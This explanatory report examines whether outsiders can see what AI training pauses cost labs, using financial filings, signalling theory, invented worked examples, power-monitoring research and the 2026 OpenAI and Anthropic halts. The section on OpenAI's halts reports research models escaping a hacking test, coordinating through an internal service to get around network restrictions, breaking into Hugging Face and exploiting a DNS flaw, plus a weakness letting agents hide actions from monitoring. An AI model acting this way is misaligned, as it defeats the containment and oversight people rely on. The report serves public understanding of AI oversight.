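# How visible the cost of an AI training pause is to outsiders

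## What does a pause cost, and why does it matter whether outsiders can see it?

An AI training pause is a decision by a frontier lab to stop or delay work on a new AI model, with safety as the stated reason. Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable models. In the simplest case, a training halt, the lab stops or delays training new models but keeps selling its existing ones. A lab can also stop selling a model that customers already use (product withdrawal), hold back a finished model or release it only to selected users (product withholding), or turn customers away. Anthropic chose a training halt on 30 November 2026, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, delayed training its next model by at least six weeks (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

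Any of these choices can mean giving up money. The amount is the lab's forgone revenue, the difference between what it earned and what it would have earned had it carried on. The second figure is a counterfactual, so nobody can observe it. The lab's own finance department can only estimate it, and outsiders have much less information to go on. This matters because labs ask governments, customers and one another to believe that they take safety seriously even when it hurts profits. When a lab makes that claim, other people look for what it gave up for safety.

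### How a frontier lab earns and spends

A lab trains a model in stages. The first and usually the largest is pre-training, in which the model learns from very large amounts of data. Later stages shape its skills and behaviour. The lab then earns its money from inference, which is running the finished model to answer customers. Training and inference both need compute, which includes specialised chips, data centres and electricity.

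The clearest figures so far come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026), the company's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, about 14 times that of the same months in 2025. Many customers pay by the token, a small unit of text, code or image that a model reads or writes, and individuals can also pay a fixed monthly subscription. Compute was the largest expense, at $8.95 billion including infrastructure. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) noted that this was 55% of revenue, down from 201% a year earlier. Anthropic made its first operating profit, close to $1 billion, in the April–June quarter.

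Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports a net loss of $80.7 billion for the half-year. Most of it, $72.4 billion, was an accounting charge, recorded because Anthropic's higher valuation had raised the value of notes that investors could swap for shares. Anyone looking for the cost of a pause in the company's net profit or loss would have to separate it from entries of that size.

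Much of the compute bill is hard to cut at short notice because labs book capacity years ahead, before they know how much customers will use. The Indian Express cites a New York Times tally of up to $807 billion in agreements that Anthropic has made for the coming decade, some of them conditional. Stopping a training run does not by itself cancel such agreements.

Revenue is less secure. Based on the retention figure in Anthropic's prospectus, existing customers had raised their spending about ninefold in a year, but customers who pay by the token can switch to a rival with their next request, at least if they have no long contract. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentator's close reading of the prospectus, notes that the company's growth slowed in the third quarter. He also reads Anthropic as claiming that it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement,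 the use of AI models to build better ones. If that is right, delaying one model also delays the next one it would have helped build, so the cost of a pause compounds.

### The costs, and the people who might look for them

A pause can cost a lab in at least five ways.

- Computing stands idle or does something less valuable. The lab still pays for the chips it booked; if it moves them to safety research or to inference, the loss shrinks to the gap in value between the two uses. The same goes for people: Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, as Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reported.
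- Revenue from the next model arrives later. Amodei called six weeks substantial because the leading US labs are often only a few months apart.
- Customers leave for a rival's better model, and some do not come back.
- Investors value the company less. This is a possibility and no more: Anthropic's shares rose on the news of its delay, as Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported.
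- Staff leave, if what they came for was work on the newest models.

Adding these costs together would count some losses twice. A share price is already an estimate of future earnings, so a lower valuation and delayed revenue are largely the same loss.

Four groups of outsiders have reasons to want to know what a pause costs. Governments must decide whether to rely on the labs' own restraint or to legislate. Amodei himself wants rules that would block the training of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety improves to match. The public, including customers, must decide whom to trust. Rivals want to know whether a competitor has really slowed down before they slow down themselves. Because they run their own training clusters, they can probably estimate the cost of an idle week better than a government can. Investors care about forgone revenue because they would have shared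 in it, but they cannot treat every sacrifice as a breach of duty. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose.

A lab would like governments to think a pause is expensive and investors to think it is cheap, but both read the same public documents. Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic's prospectus played down the company's willingness to bear real costs for safety. Something similar happens in environmental reporting. Kim and Lyon (2015), discussed in *Same Firms, Different Verdicts* (Ashok Kumar and Sieradzki, 2026), found US companies understating their environmental performance when their investors favoured deregulation. So if a lab reports that a pause cost it little, that is weak evidence that the pause was cheap.

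### Why a signal has to cost the insincere more

Economists call an act a costly signal when it conveys intent because someone without that intent would find it too expensive. The standard model comes from Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973). In the model, an employer cannot tell when hiring how productive an applicant will be. The employer can see traits the applicant cannot change, which Spence called indices, and traits the applicant can change at a cost, which he called signals. His main example of a signal was education. Spence showed that education can sort applicants even if it does not make them more productive, provided it costs the more productive applicants less. If it cost everyone the same, all applicants would face the same trade-off and make the same choice, so the employer would learn nothing from it.

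In his example, one group of workers is worth 1 to the employer and the other is worth 2. A quantity *y* of education costs the less productive group *y* and the more productive group *y*/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y\** of education and 1 to everyone else. The less productive group skips the education if 1 > 2 − *y\**, which means *y\** > 1. The more productive group gets it if 2 − *y\**/2 > 1, which means *y\** < 2. Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore separates the groups perfectly, and which of these infinitely many thresholds prevails depends on what employers happen to believe. Likewise, the theory doesn't determine how many weeks a pause must last to be serious.

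Spence's model needs some adjustment to fit AI labs. A week without training may cost a sincere lab and an insincere one the same amount of money, but a lab that fears its next model benefits more because it wants the extra time. Spence allows for this by counting psychic costs along with monetary ones. Feedback is a harder problem. Spence's employer learns after hiring how good the worker is and corrects any mistaken belief, but outsiders may never learn whether a lab was sincere. Another difference helps outsiders. Spence assumed a large number of applicants who appear too rarely to build reputations, whereas the few frontier labs keep returning with new models, so their track records can partly replace costs as evidence of sincerity.

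### When the sender pays

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) applied the idea to governments trying to make their threats and promises credible to other governments. A leader can sink costs by doing something expensive up front, such as mobilising troops, or tie his hands by making a public commitment that will lose him support at home if he fails to follow through. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and they do better on average by tying their hands, even though being able to do so raises the risk of war. Fearon admitted that the no-bluffing result is puzzling, because the reasoning behind it does not seem to operate in every real case.

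Quek (2020) noticed in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* that Fearon's two kinds of costly signal differ both in when the sender incurs the cost and in whether the sender's later conduct changes it. Separating these two differences gives four kinds of cost. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) applied them to AI in its 2023 brief *Decoding Intentions*, the source of the examples below.

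| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Does later conduct change the bill? | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Up front | No | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Tied hands | Later | Yes: the sender pays only if it breaks its word | Public commitments to test models |
| Installment | Later, in one payment or several | No | Continuing verification of AI systems |
| Reducible | Up front | Yes: the sender can win the money back by following through | Investments in more interpretable models |

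CSET defines costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender will pay a price if it backs down. Read strictly, this definition excludes sunk and installment costs, which the sender pays whether or not it backs down, so CSET's list of four types of costly signal, which includes both, is a better guide. A training pause is mostly an installment cost, because the lab pays week by week and has paid almost nothing on the day of the announcement. Quek distinguishes installments the sender cannot escape from those it can stop paying, and thinks the second kind may need the support of a tied-hands promise, which is costly to break. A lab can restart training whenever it likes, so it matters whether the lab publicly commits to a minimum length, which critics could then hold it to.

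The brief's case study of private labs compares the "system card" that OpenAI published with GPT-4, a document about the model's risks, to Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot Claude until another company had released a similarly capable product. The brief classes the delay as an installment cost, because Anthropic accepted possible losses of future revenue, and adds that the company aimed to promote industry norms, not to win the money back through market share. That claim about Anthropic's aim assumes what a signal is supposed to establish. Amodei later said that Anthropic lost the lead in consumer AI by waiting, according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*. He may well be right, but he is an interested party, and nobody can check what would have happened if Claude had launched first.

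### Two labs and an eight-week pause

In this invented example, a pause costs each of two labs $100 million a week in lost revenue. The sincere lab thinks its next model is dangerous and wants time to make it safer, while the insincere lab wants only a reputation for sincerity. The sincere lab values each extra week of safety work at $60 million, so its net cost is $40 million a week. The insincere lab places no value on that work, so its net cost is the full $100 million. Outsiders consider any lab sincere if it pauses for long enough, and that reputation is worth $500 million to either lab through benefits such as lighter regulation or loyal customers.

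| Length outsiders demand | Net cost to the sincere lab | Net cost to the insincere lab | Who pauses for $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks | $120 million | $300 million | Both |
| 8 weeks | $320 million | $800 million | Only the sincere lab |
| 15 weeks | $600 million | $1,500 million | Neither |

The insincere lab breaks even on a pause of five weeks, and the sincere lab on one of twelve and a half. At any length in between, only the sincere lab pauses, so outsiders who infer sincerity from the pause are correct.

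The window shifts as the credit grows. If the credit is $900 million, the insincere lab will also pause for eight weeks. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) identifies this weakness in signals between states about powerful AI, because where the eventual gains are enormous, an aggressive actor can gain by feigning restraint and waiting. The paper adds that the standard models treat the sender's character as fixed, whereas governments change personnel and people change their minds. The same problem applies to labs, which can change chief executives.

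If outsiders can see that a pause lasts eight weeks but not what it costs, the insincere lab can wait for a stretch when it would have trained little anyway, because new chips are late or the data are not ready, and announce its pause then. Its cost falls to $20 million a week, or $160 million in total, which is well below the $500 million prize. The sincere lab pauses when its safety work requires it and bears the full cost. The two announcements look the same, so outsiders who thought the two types equally likely beforehand should still think so afterwards.

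Suppose outsiders understand all this and halve the credit, to $250 million. The insincere lab still comes out $90 million ahead, but the sincere lab, with its net cost of $320 million, would lose $70 million, so it does not pause. Only cheap pauses remain, outsiders learn to ignore them, and the credit falls to nothing. A lab that valued the safety work at more than $100 million a week would pause even without credit. Labs that care about safety, but not enough to bear the whole cost themselves, would stop pausing.

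Corporate climate reporting offers a rough parallel. Ashok Kumar and Sieradzki compared what 200 large European companies disclosed about climate in 2023 with their actual emissions. The gap between disclosure and performance was narrower at companies that used more renewable energy or made larger environmental investments, both of which cost money. It was wider at companies that had endorsed a voluntary disclosure framework, which costs little. These are correlations from a single year, and the endorsement result depends on a small group of companies that had not endorsed the framework. The renewable-energy result seems more robust, since it held when the researchers swapped one environmental rating for another. They argue that when investors cannot tell good disclosure from good performance, honest disclosure is no longer rewarded, which is roughly what happens to the sincere lab above.

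### The act, the cost and the reason

To judge a pause, outsiders need to know whether the lab paused, what the pause cost it, and whether safety was the reason. They can know any one of these without knowing the others.

*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) proposes judging a signal by its "fakeability", meaning how easy it is to send the signal without doing what it claims. A lab could easily fake an announcement that it has halted training, at least for a while, because few outsiders can tell whether a cluster of chips is idle or busy. Evaluators inside the company could tell, and Amodei has proposed a similar arrangement with "employee-like access".

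An evaluator who sees that the chips are idle still can't see the sales that the next model would have made. A visible loss may also have nothing to do with a pause. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026) reports that in October 2026 some investors cut their estimate of Anthropic's worth from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week, after the company disclosed some financial details at an investor event. If a pause had happened that week, an outsider could easily have blamed it for the whole drop.

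The reason is the hardest of the three to establish. Labs may stop training because of a chip shortage, intervention by a court or government, or an incident they would rather not describe. Amodei said no specific incident prompted Anthropic's delay, Ortutay reported, and most outsiders have only his word for it. A leaked memo or a candid employee could reveal the motive and still leave the cost unknown. Evidence of cost bears on motive only through Spence's condition, under which a large loss counts in a lab's favour if an insincere lab would have avoided it. A lab whose training run has failed also loses weeks and a lot of money, but not by choice, and it has a strong incentive to call the result a safety pause.

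## If a lab stops training but keeps selling, where does the cost fall and when?

A training halt costs a lab almost no revenue while it lasts, because customers keep paying for the models already on sale. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option of slowing or pausing frontier AI development. The blogger manton (2026) remarked in *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* that a pause by its competitors would be rather convenient for a company with billions of dollars coming in, since that revenue would continue.

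A lab that stops training but keeps selling bears the cost later, as lost growth from the date when its next model would have gone on sale. Anthropic told investors in its draft prospectus that new models drive usage and revenue, and that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to stay competitive, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. If so, a gap in releases reduces the lab's revenue without showing up as an expense.

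### Profits after a firm stops

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this situation with two firms developing a technology that might cause a disaster. Each firm's technology improves at a constant speed until the firm stops, and a firm that stops can never start again. A firm's profit at any moment rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. Until both firms stop, there is a risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. A firm that stops alone keeps earning profits from what it has already built, but those profits fall as its rival's technology improves.

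In one version of the model, a firm's profit is exp(*αx* − *βy*), where *x* is its own technology and *y* is its rival's. If the firm stops while its rival keeps advancing, *x* stays constant and profit shrinks at the rate *β*. If the firm had continued, profit would have changed at the rate *α* − *β*. The difference between the two rates is *α*, so after a time *d* the stopped firm earns only exp(−*αd*) of what it would have earned. This fraction doesn't depend on *β*, because the rival would have advanced either way. An outsider who uses the fall in profit after the firm stops to measure the cost of stopping is therefore measuring *β* instead of *α*.

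Several of the model's assumptions fit a six-week delay badly. Fudenberg and Koh justify irreversible stopping by the cost of rebuilding teams and infrastructure, but a lab that delays one training run keeps both. It also continues its other research, whereas a firm that stops in the model makes no progress. The model has only two firms, fewer than the frontier has, although Fudenberg and Koh argue that their upper limit on how far firms race also holds for larger numbers. The least suitable assumption may be that risk depends only on how advanced the technology is. Waiting makes nothing safer in the model, but Anthropic said it delayed to improve security and alignment before training its next AI model.

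Fudenberg and Koh leave restarting to future work, but their profit formula can be extended to cover it. A firm that stops for a time *d* and then resumes at its old speed stays *d* behind where it would have been. Until it catches up, it earns exp(−*αd*) of the profit it would have earned without the pause, so a temporary halt can cause a lasting percentage loss.

### A launch that slips by a month and a half

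A hypothetical lab plans to start pre-training a model on 1 January and launch it on 1 July. It pauses training for a month and a half, so the launch slips to mid-August. On 1 July its run-rate revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a year, is $80 billion. Sales grow 2% a month without a new model and 6% a month with one. These figures are invented.

The delay replaces a month and a half of 6% monthly growth with a month and a half of 2% monthly growth. From mid-August, revenue is therefore about 5.6% lower than it would have been, since (1.02/1.06)^1.5 ≈ 0.944. The lab was earning $20 billion a quarter when the launch should have happened, and 5.6% of that is $1.1 billion. The gap in dollars grows as sales grow. The table shows it for three quarters, in billions of dollars, with the forgone revenue calculated before rounding.

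| Quarter | Revenue with the delay | Revenue without it | Forgone revenue | Growth on the previous quarter, with the delay | The same, without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April–June | 19.4 | 19.4 | 0 | 6% | 6% |
| July–September | 20.9 | 21.9 | 0.9 | 8% | 13% |
| October–December | 24.6 | 26.0 | 1.5 | 17% | 19% |
| January–March | 29.3 | 31.0 | 1.7 | 19% | 19% |

The lab's quarterly reports would contain the second and fifth columns. The reports for January–March and April–June, which cover the halt and the months after it, show no loss because none has occurred yet. The lab first forgoes revenue in July–September, so the first report affected appears at least nine months after the halt began. That report shows growth rising from 6% to 8%, and the next shows growth of 17%, which looks like very good news. By the following spring, the lab is growing at the same rate as it would have without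 the delay, so its growth rate no longer shows any effect of the halt, even though the lab has by then forgone about $4.1 billion and is still earning 5.6% less than it could have.

An analyst who knew the launch had slipped could try to reconstruct the third column, but would have to guess how fast sales would have grown with the new model. A guess of 4% a month instead of 6% would put the shortfall at 2.9%, about half the true figure. It would also be hard to tell the effect of the delay from other causes. When Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026, Mowshowitz attributed it to models that had compared poorly with rivals' for a while, and mentioned claims that usage is seasonal. A late launch could have produced the same slowdown.

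Outsiders may learn little about the cost from the lab's own statements. Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes Amodei's claim that Anthropic has "at many points" given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for its mission, but the quoted sentence includes no figure.

The example is crude, since the gap would narrow if some customers waited for the late model and bought heavily in August, and widen if others signed contracts with a rival in July. The lab would also lose less profit than revenue, because it spends less on serving customers when it sells less. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that Anthropic keeps 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after serving costs, and 66 cents after partner fees and marketing as well. At 66 cents, the $1.5 billion of revenue forgone in October–December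 would be about $1 billion of profit.

### What happens to the chips

A lab that halts a training run has chips to spare, and whether the halt costs anything in the meantime depends on how the lab uses them. The best published breakdown of a frontier lab's computing comes from Tom's Hardware, which based it on Anthropic's prospectus and partly on its own estimates. In the first half of 2026, at most 27% of Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure went to serving paying customers, down from 44% a year earlier. At least 66%, or $5.93 billion, went to training, research and internal use. The small remainder went to free access to Claude.

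Anthropic's $5.93 billion covers all training, research and internal use. Nobody outside the company knows how much of it went on pre-training, so it gives only a rough ceiling on the cost of a delayed run. At the same rate, six weeks of this spending would come to about $1.4 billion, and a single delayed run would account for some part of that. Anthropic's spending has probably risen since.

A lab that stops training could use the freed chips to serve customers. Anthropic runs its computing as one shared pool and told investors that customer demand exceeds what it can supply. For every dollar it spent on serving customers in the first half of 2026, it took in almost $7 of revenue. Extra capacity would probably earn less than that average, because the customers with unmet demand may pay less and a cluster set up for training may need work before it can serve anyone. But if Anthropic moved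 a tenth of its research computing to customers for six weeks, about $140 million worth, and earned half the average on it, it would take in nearly $500 million in extra revenue.

A lab in this position would report higher sales during its halt than if it had kept training. The loss would follow months later, in a different quarter and possibly a different financial year, so anyone who looked at revenue around the time of the halt would conclude that stopping had been good for business.

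There are reasons to doubt that Anthropic did this on a large scale. Mathur reported that it moved staff to safety projects from its inference teams as well as from pre-training, and taking people off inference would not help it serve more customers. It could also have given the chips to safety research, where they would bring in no revenue. That research had room to grow, since safety used 6% of Anthropic's computing for AI research and development in a sample week in July, according to The Indian Express.

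If the chips stand idle, Anthropic has few ways to cut the bill. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* cites a Reuters finding that about 80% of Anthropic's planned spending either can't be cancelled or is owed regardless of use. Of the large contracts that Tom's Hardware lists, the most flexible is for Nvidia chips from SpaceXAI. Anthropic can leave it on 90 days' notice once an initial period ends in early 2027, but a six-week pause is shorter than the notice period.

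The accounts would not show idle chips separately either. Anthropic records the expense as computing becomes available to it, so the total is the same whether the chips are idle or busy. Moving chips from training to serving would change the accounts slightly, because their cost would move from research and development to cost of revenue. But Anthropic's cost of revenue grew about 2.3-fold in a year without any such move, so a few weeks of extra serving would be hard to detect.

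### How fast customers leave an overtaken model

The 5.6% in the example depends heavily on the assumption that sales of the old models keep growing at 2% a month. If they grew at 4%, the shortfall would be 2.8%. If customers left so quickly that sales shrank by 2% a month, it would be 11.1%. The size of the shortfall therefore depends on how customers behave when a rival has something better, and there is little evidence on that.

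*Demand for LLMs* (2025) tracked usage around three model releases on OpenRouter, a service through which developers can send requests to many companies' models. Use of each new model rose quickly, then levelled off within a few weeks. A new Claude model drew mainly on people who had been using an earlier Claude of the same class, while at least one of the other releases seemed to enlarge the market without any obvious effect on existing models. Many users also used several models at once, and coders did not settle on a single best one.

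Both patterns make a short delay look cheaper than one might fear. If a new model mostly replaces the lab's own older one, the lab loses only the extra spending that the upgrade would have brought. If a rival's release mostly creates new demand, the delayed lab keeps its existing customers but misses out on new ones. But these data are from early 2025, and OpenRouter's users find switching unusually easy. A bank that has built Claude into its software would presumably be slower to leave and to return.

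*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) points to the same conclusion for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Older versions stayed in use alongside newer ones, and the paper suggests that customers' existing software influences which model they choose. It warns against using its data to estimate how quickly new models replace old ones, because the data cover a single moment. Customers also sometimes prefer the older model. In Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a developer sharply critical of Anthropic reports going back from Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.5 within weeks because the newer model had stopped following instructions.

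Averages can hide the sudden loss of a large customer. Two customers supplied nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, and many of its largest clients had no long-term contract, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026). Losing the larger of those two would have cut revenue by roughly an eighth or more, at least twice the shortfall in the example. The ninefold rise in existing customers' spending would not necessarily show such a loss, because it is a net figure, as The Indian Express explains. It would be the same if half of a group of equally large customers had left and the other half had increased their spending eighteenfold.

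None of this evidence measures how many customers leave a leading lab in the six weeks after a rival overtakes it. On balance, it suggests slower growth rather than a mass departure of customers, so growth of 2% a month seems a more reasonable guess than a decline of 2%, at least for a short delay.

### Watching the data centre

Outsiders who can learn little about the halt from a lab's finances would also struggle to detect it from satellite images. These can show buildings, cooling equipment, construction work and perhaps heat, but chips give off heat whether they are training a model or answering customers. A lab that moved its chips to inference would use about as much power in total as before. Much of the computing also happens in other companies' data centres, next to other tenants' machines.

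Training differs from inference in how its power use fluctuates. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute at full power, then pause together about once a second to exchange results. Inference doesn't require these pauses because the chips can handle separate batches of requests independently. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) reports that when Llama 3.1 405B was being trained, power use across the data centre jumped instantly by tens of megawatts. These swings are averaged out in a monthly electricity bill, and even in a reading taken every minute.

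Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, studied how well a faster meter could detect training. A hot or faulty chip slows the whole training run, which makes the frequency of the power signal drift, so they used a method from sonar that tracks a drifting frequency. They tested it on simulated five-minute power recordings. When the operator did not try to hide the training, the method caught at least 96% of runs with a 1% false alarm rate. It needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second and that the operator does not control.

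A lab that only pretended to stop training would try to hide its activity, and the two papers seem to disagree about how hard that would be. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says an operator could disguise sudden power swings with little loss of performance, for instance by adding servers gradually. Kimpson and colleagues found hiding harder. Of the eight ways they tried, only extreme variation in the amount of work per step defeated their detection method. It concealed training in up to 73% of five-minute readings, but a full day of readings still exposed at least 87% of the runs. In small-scale tests, the operator also needed 93–267% more computing to train an equally good model. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of detector, since Kimpson and colleagues also found that simpler methods that look for a fixed frequency are easy to fool.

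Their results do not come from a real data centre, and other machinery with a similar rhythm can set off the alarm. The simulation compares a site where one huge training run takes 90% of the peak power for AI work with a site where inference takes that share. The more basic difficulty with a training halt is that a lab that delays pre-training one model may still fine-tune others, run experiments and train models for safety research. The meter would then correctly detect training even though the halt was genuine. To confirm the halt, someone would have to know which model each run belonged to and when the lab had originally meant to start. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the November date from which the company counts its six-week delay.

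Rivals face the same problem, which raises the cost of stopping first in Fudenberg and Koh's model. A firm in the model learns that its rival has stopped only after a random lag. Until then it keeps advancing, which erodes the stopped firm's profits and prolongs the risk of disaster. In one of the paper's examples, stopping is worth 10 times a firm's current profit per period if both firms stop at once, but only 0.74 times if the rival never notices. Racing forever is worth 1.18 times. Stopping first is therefore worthwhile only if the rival is likely enough to notice and stop too. If firms learn of each other's stops too slowly, both can end up racing until the disaster comes.

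Faster detection can make it harder for firms to stop, because each loses less by racing until its rival has visibly stopped. In another of the paper's examples, each firm sees only about an 8% chance that its rival is the kind that would ever stop. As detection speeds up from a slow start, the firms first become unable to stop together, since each prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped. Detection then has to become about four times faster before either firm is willing to stop first.

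## What did the training halts of 2026 let outsiders see?

Outsiders could learn of the training halts of 2026 from the labs' own announcements. OpenAI announced a halt in August and a wider one in September, and Anthropic announced a delay on 30 November. The announcements are fairly specific about the safety work but much vaguer about dates and costs.

### Two weeks in August

In July, OpenAI's research models escaped a hacking test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had isolated the models from one another, but they used an internal software service as a message board to share ways around the network restrictions, according to Huxiu's *阿莫迪让AI自己“长”出道德，终于见效了？* (2026). OpenAI immediately stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. On 7 August it announced that Astra, an unreleased model,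 might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities.

OpenAI disclosed the training halt on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In reinforcement learning, which usually comes after pre-training, a model attempts tasks and learns from the scores it gets. The largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold while smaller runs went ahead. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that work on customer products also continued. OpenAI's announcement did not take any model off sale.

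Reuters asked OpenAI when the two weeks had begun but got no reply, according to The Standard's *OpenAI slows AI model development after agent hacks Hugging Face during testing*. The length of the longer hold is also unclear. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the large run restarted on 28 August, but not when it had stopped or when it should have begun. The delay would be almost four weeks if counted from 1 August, but less than two if counted from 15 August.

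The training run that OpenAI put on hold was for future versions of GPT-6 Astra. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the pause would affect later releases, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Outsiders could easily confuse this run with the one that produced Astra itself, which launched on 3 September, six days after the restart. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that OpenAI had built Astra on its largest-ever training run, with more than 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. Anyone who confused the two runs would conclude that the delayed product came out almost as soon as the hold ended. Any revenue lost through the hold would be missing from sales of Astra's successors, which outsiders had even less basis for predicting.

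OpenAI wrote that it had also delayed parts of Astra's development and release, but outsiders had no firm release date from which to measure the delay. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official who said that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plans to delay the release. The official could confirm that OpenAI had told the government about a plan, which is more than outsiders usually get, but did not give the delay's length or cost.

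OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". The one number it gave for the new safeguards was that monitoring takes computing equal to roughly 20% of the inference it monitors. OpenAI will keep paying for monitoring after the pause, so this is a running cost of the safeguards. The cost of the monitored inference is unknown. If it is $100 million a year, monitoring adds $20 million, and if it is $1 billion, $200 million. The only dollar figure in Fortune's report came from outside experts, who estimated that OpenAI spent $4 million to $15 million on computing to investigate the hack. Neither number measures the cost of the pause, though someone looking for that cost could easily mistake either for it.

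OpenAI's reasons are mixed. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but its post lists the break-in first of two developments that made the work more urgent. Fortune noted that the Preparedness Framework had also committed OpenAI to pausing a model's development at the Critical level. In Quek's terms, OpenAI had tied its hands, and it would have lost some credibility by ignoring the framework. The pause may therefore partly show that OpenAI keeps its promises, which is useful to know but is weaker evidence of how much it would sacrifice without one. In OpenAI's favour, it began holding back work on Astra when it only suspected that the model was at the Critical level, before confirming this on 1 September.

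### Eleven days in September

The new safeguards did not prevent another escape in September, when a research model exploited a misconfigured DNS resolver, a service that looks up internet addresses, and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI then stopped training, evaluating and internally using its most capable models. The pause did not cover models already on sale, though Huxiu reported that OpenAI also cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

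OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after stopping, according to a company statement quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. But it disclosed the restart only on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Until then, anyone relying on the company's announcements would have thought the pause was still going on, and by 23 October it would have seemed 33 days long instead of 11.

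If outsiders give a lab credit for the length of a pause, the lab gains from announcing the end late. OpenAI may have waited for another reason, since its 23 October post, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, also described security flaws, and companies often don't disclose flaws until they are fixed. Outsiders can tell how long a pause lasted only if the lab reports both when it started and when it ended.

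News reports also disagree about when the pause began. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the model's escape to 2 September, while Huxiu dates it to 20 September. Counting back 11 days from 1 October gives 20 September, so NDTV's syndicated report probably dropped the zero from "20". Someone who read only that report would have thought the pause lasted about four weeks.

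Outsiders can check some of the safety work. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and the agents found a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that much web software uses. Brotli's maintainers have since released updated versions and published a record of the flaw, which is public evidence that OpenAI was testing its defences seriously. The testing also makes it unlikely that all the chips stood idle. OpenAI described it as "high-compute" and used its strongest models, so it may well have used some of the computing that the pause freed. There is no public information on how much of that computing it used or what that computing would have earned elsewhere.

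Two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examined OpenAI's systems more closely in a pilot review earlier in the year. On 22 October they reported that they had found several new weaknesses, including one that would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reported that the two organisations had not verified the fixes. Their findings make it more believable that OpenAI had a real security problem to work on, but do not cover how much training it gave up.

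InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported that OpenAI has since said the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage. The claim supports a proposal from Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, for shared safety standards, so that labs taking more precautions would not fall behind. OpenAI cited the pause as a choice it had to make without knowing whether other labs applied comparable standards. The argument is reasonable, but it is stronger the more the pause hurt OpenAI, so the company had little reason to play down the harm. According to Huxiu, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* of 18 November also conceded that stricter safety standards had slowed the company's releases.

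In the same proposal, OpenAI wants to base capability limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. It has published its own models' progress on this measure, and a long enough pause should appear there as a flat stretch. But the figures come from OpenAI's internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them, and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that they are hard to compare between labs. He also accepts that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Labs produce many of those gains through reinforcement learning, which is what OpenAI paused, so even an accurate perplexity chart might not show how far the pause set OpenAI back.

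### Anthropic moves a start date

Anthropic delayed the start of a training run rather than interrupting one. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had moved the start of pre-training from November to January, a delay of "at least six weeks", mainly to improve the next model's alignment and the security of its weights (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, a post on the forum LessWrong). The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run it. Ortutay reported that Amodei said the delay would be longer if Anthropic was not satisfied by January.

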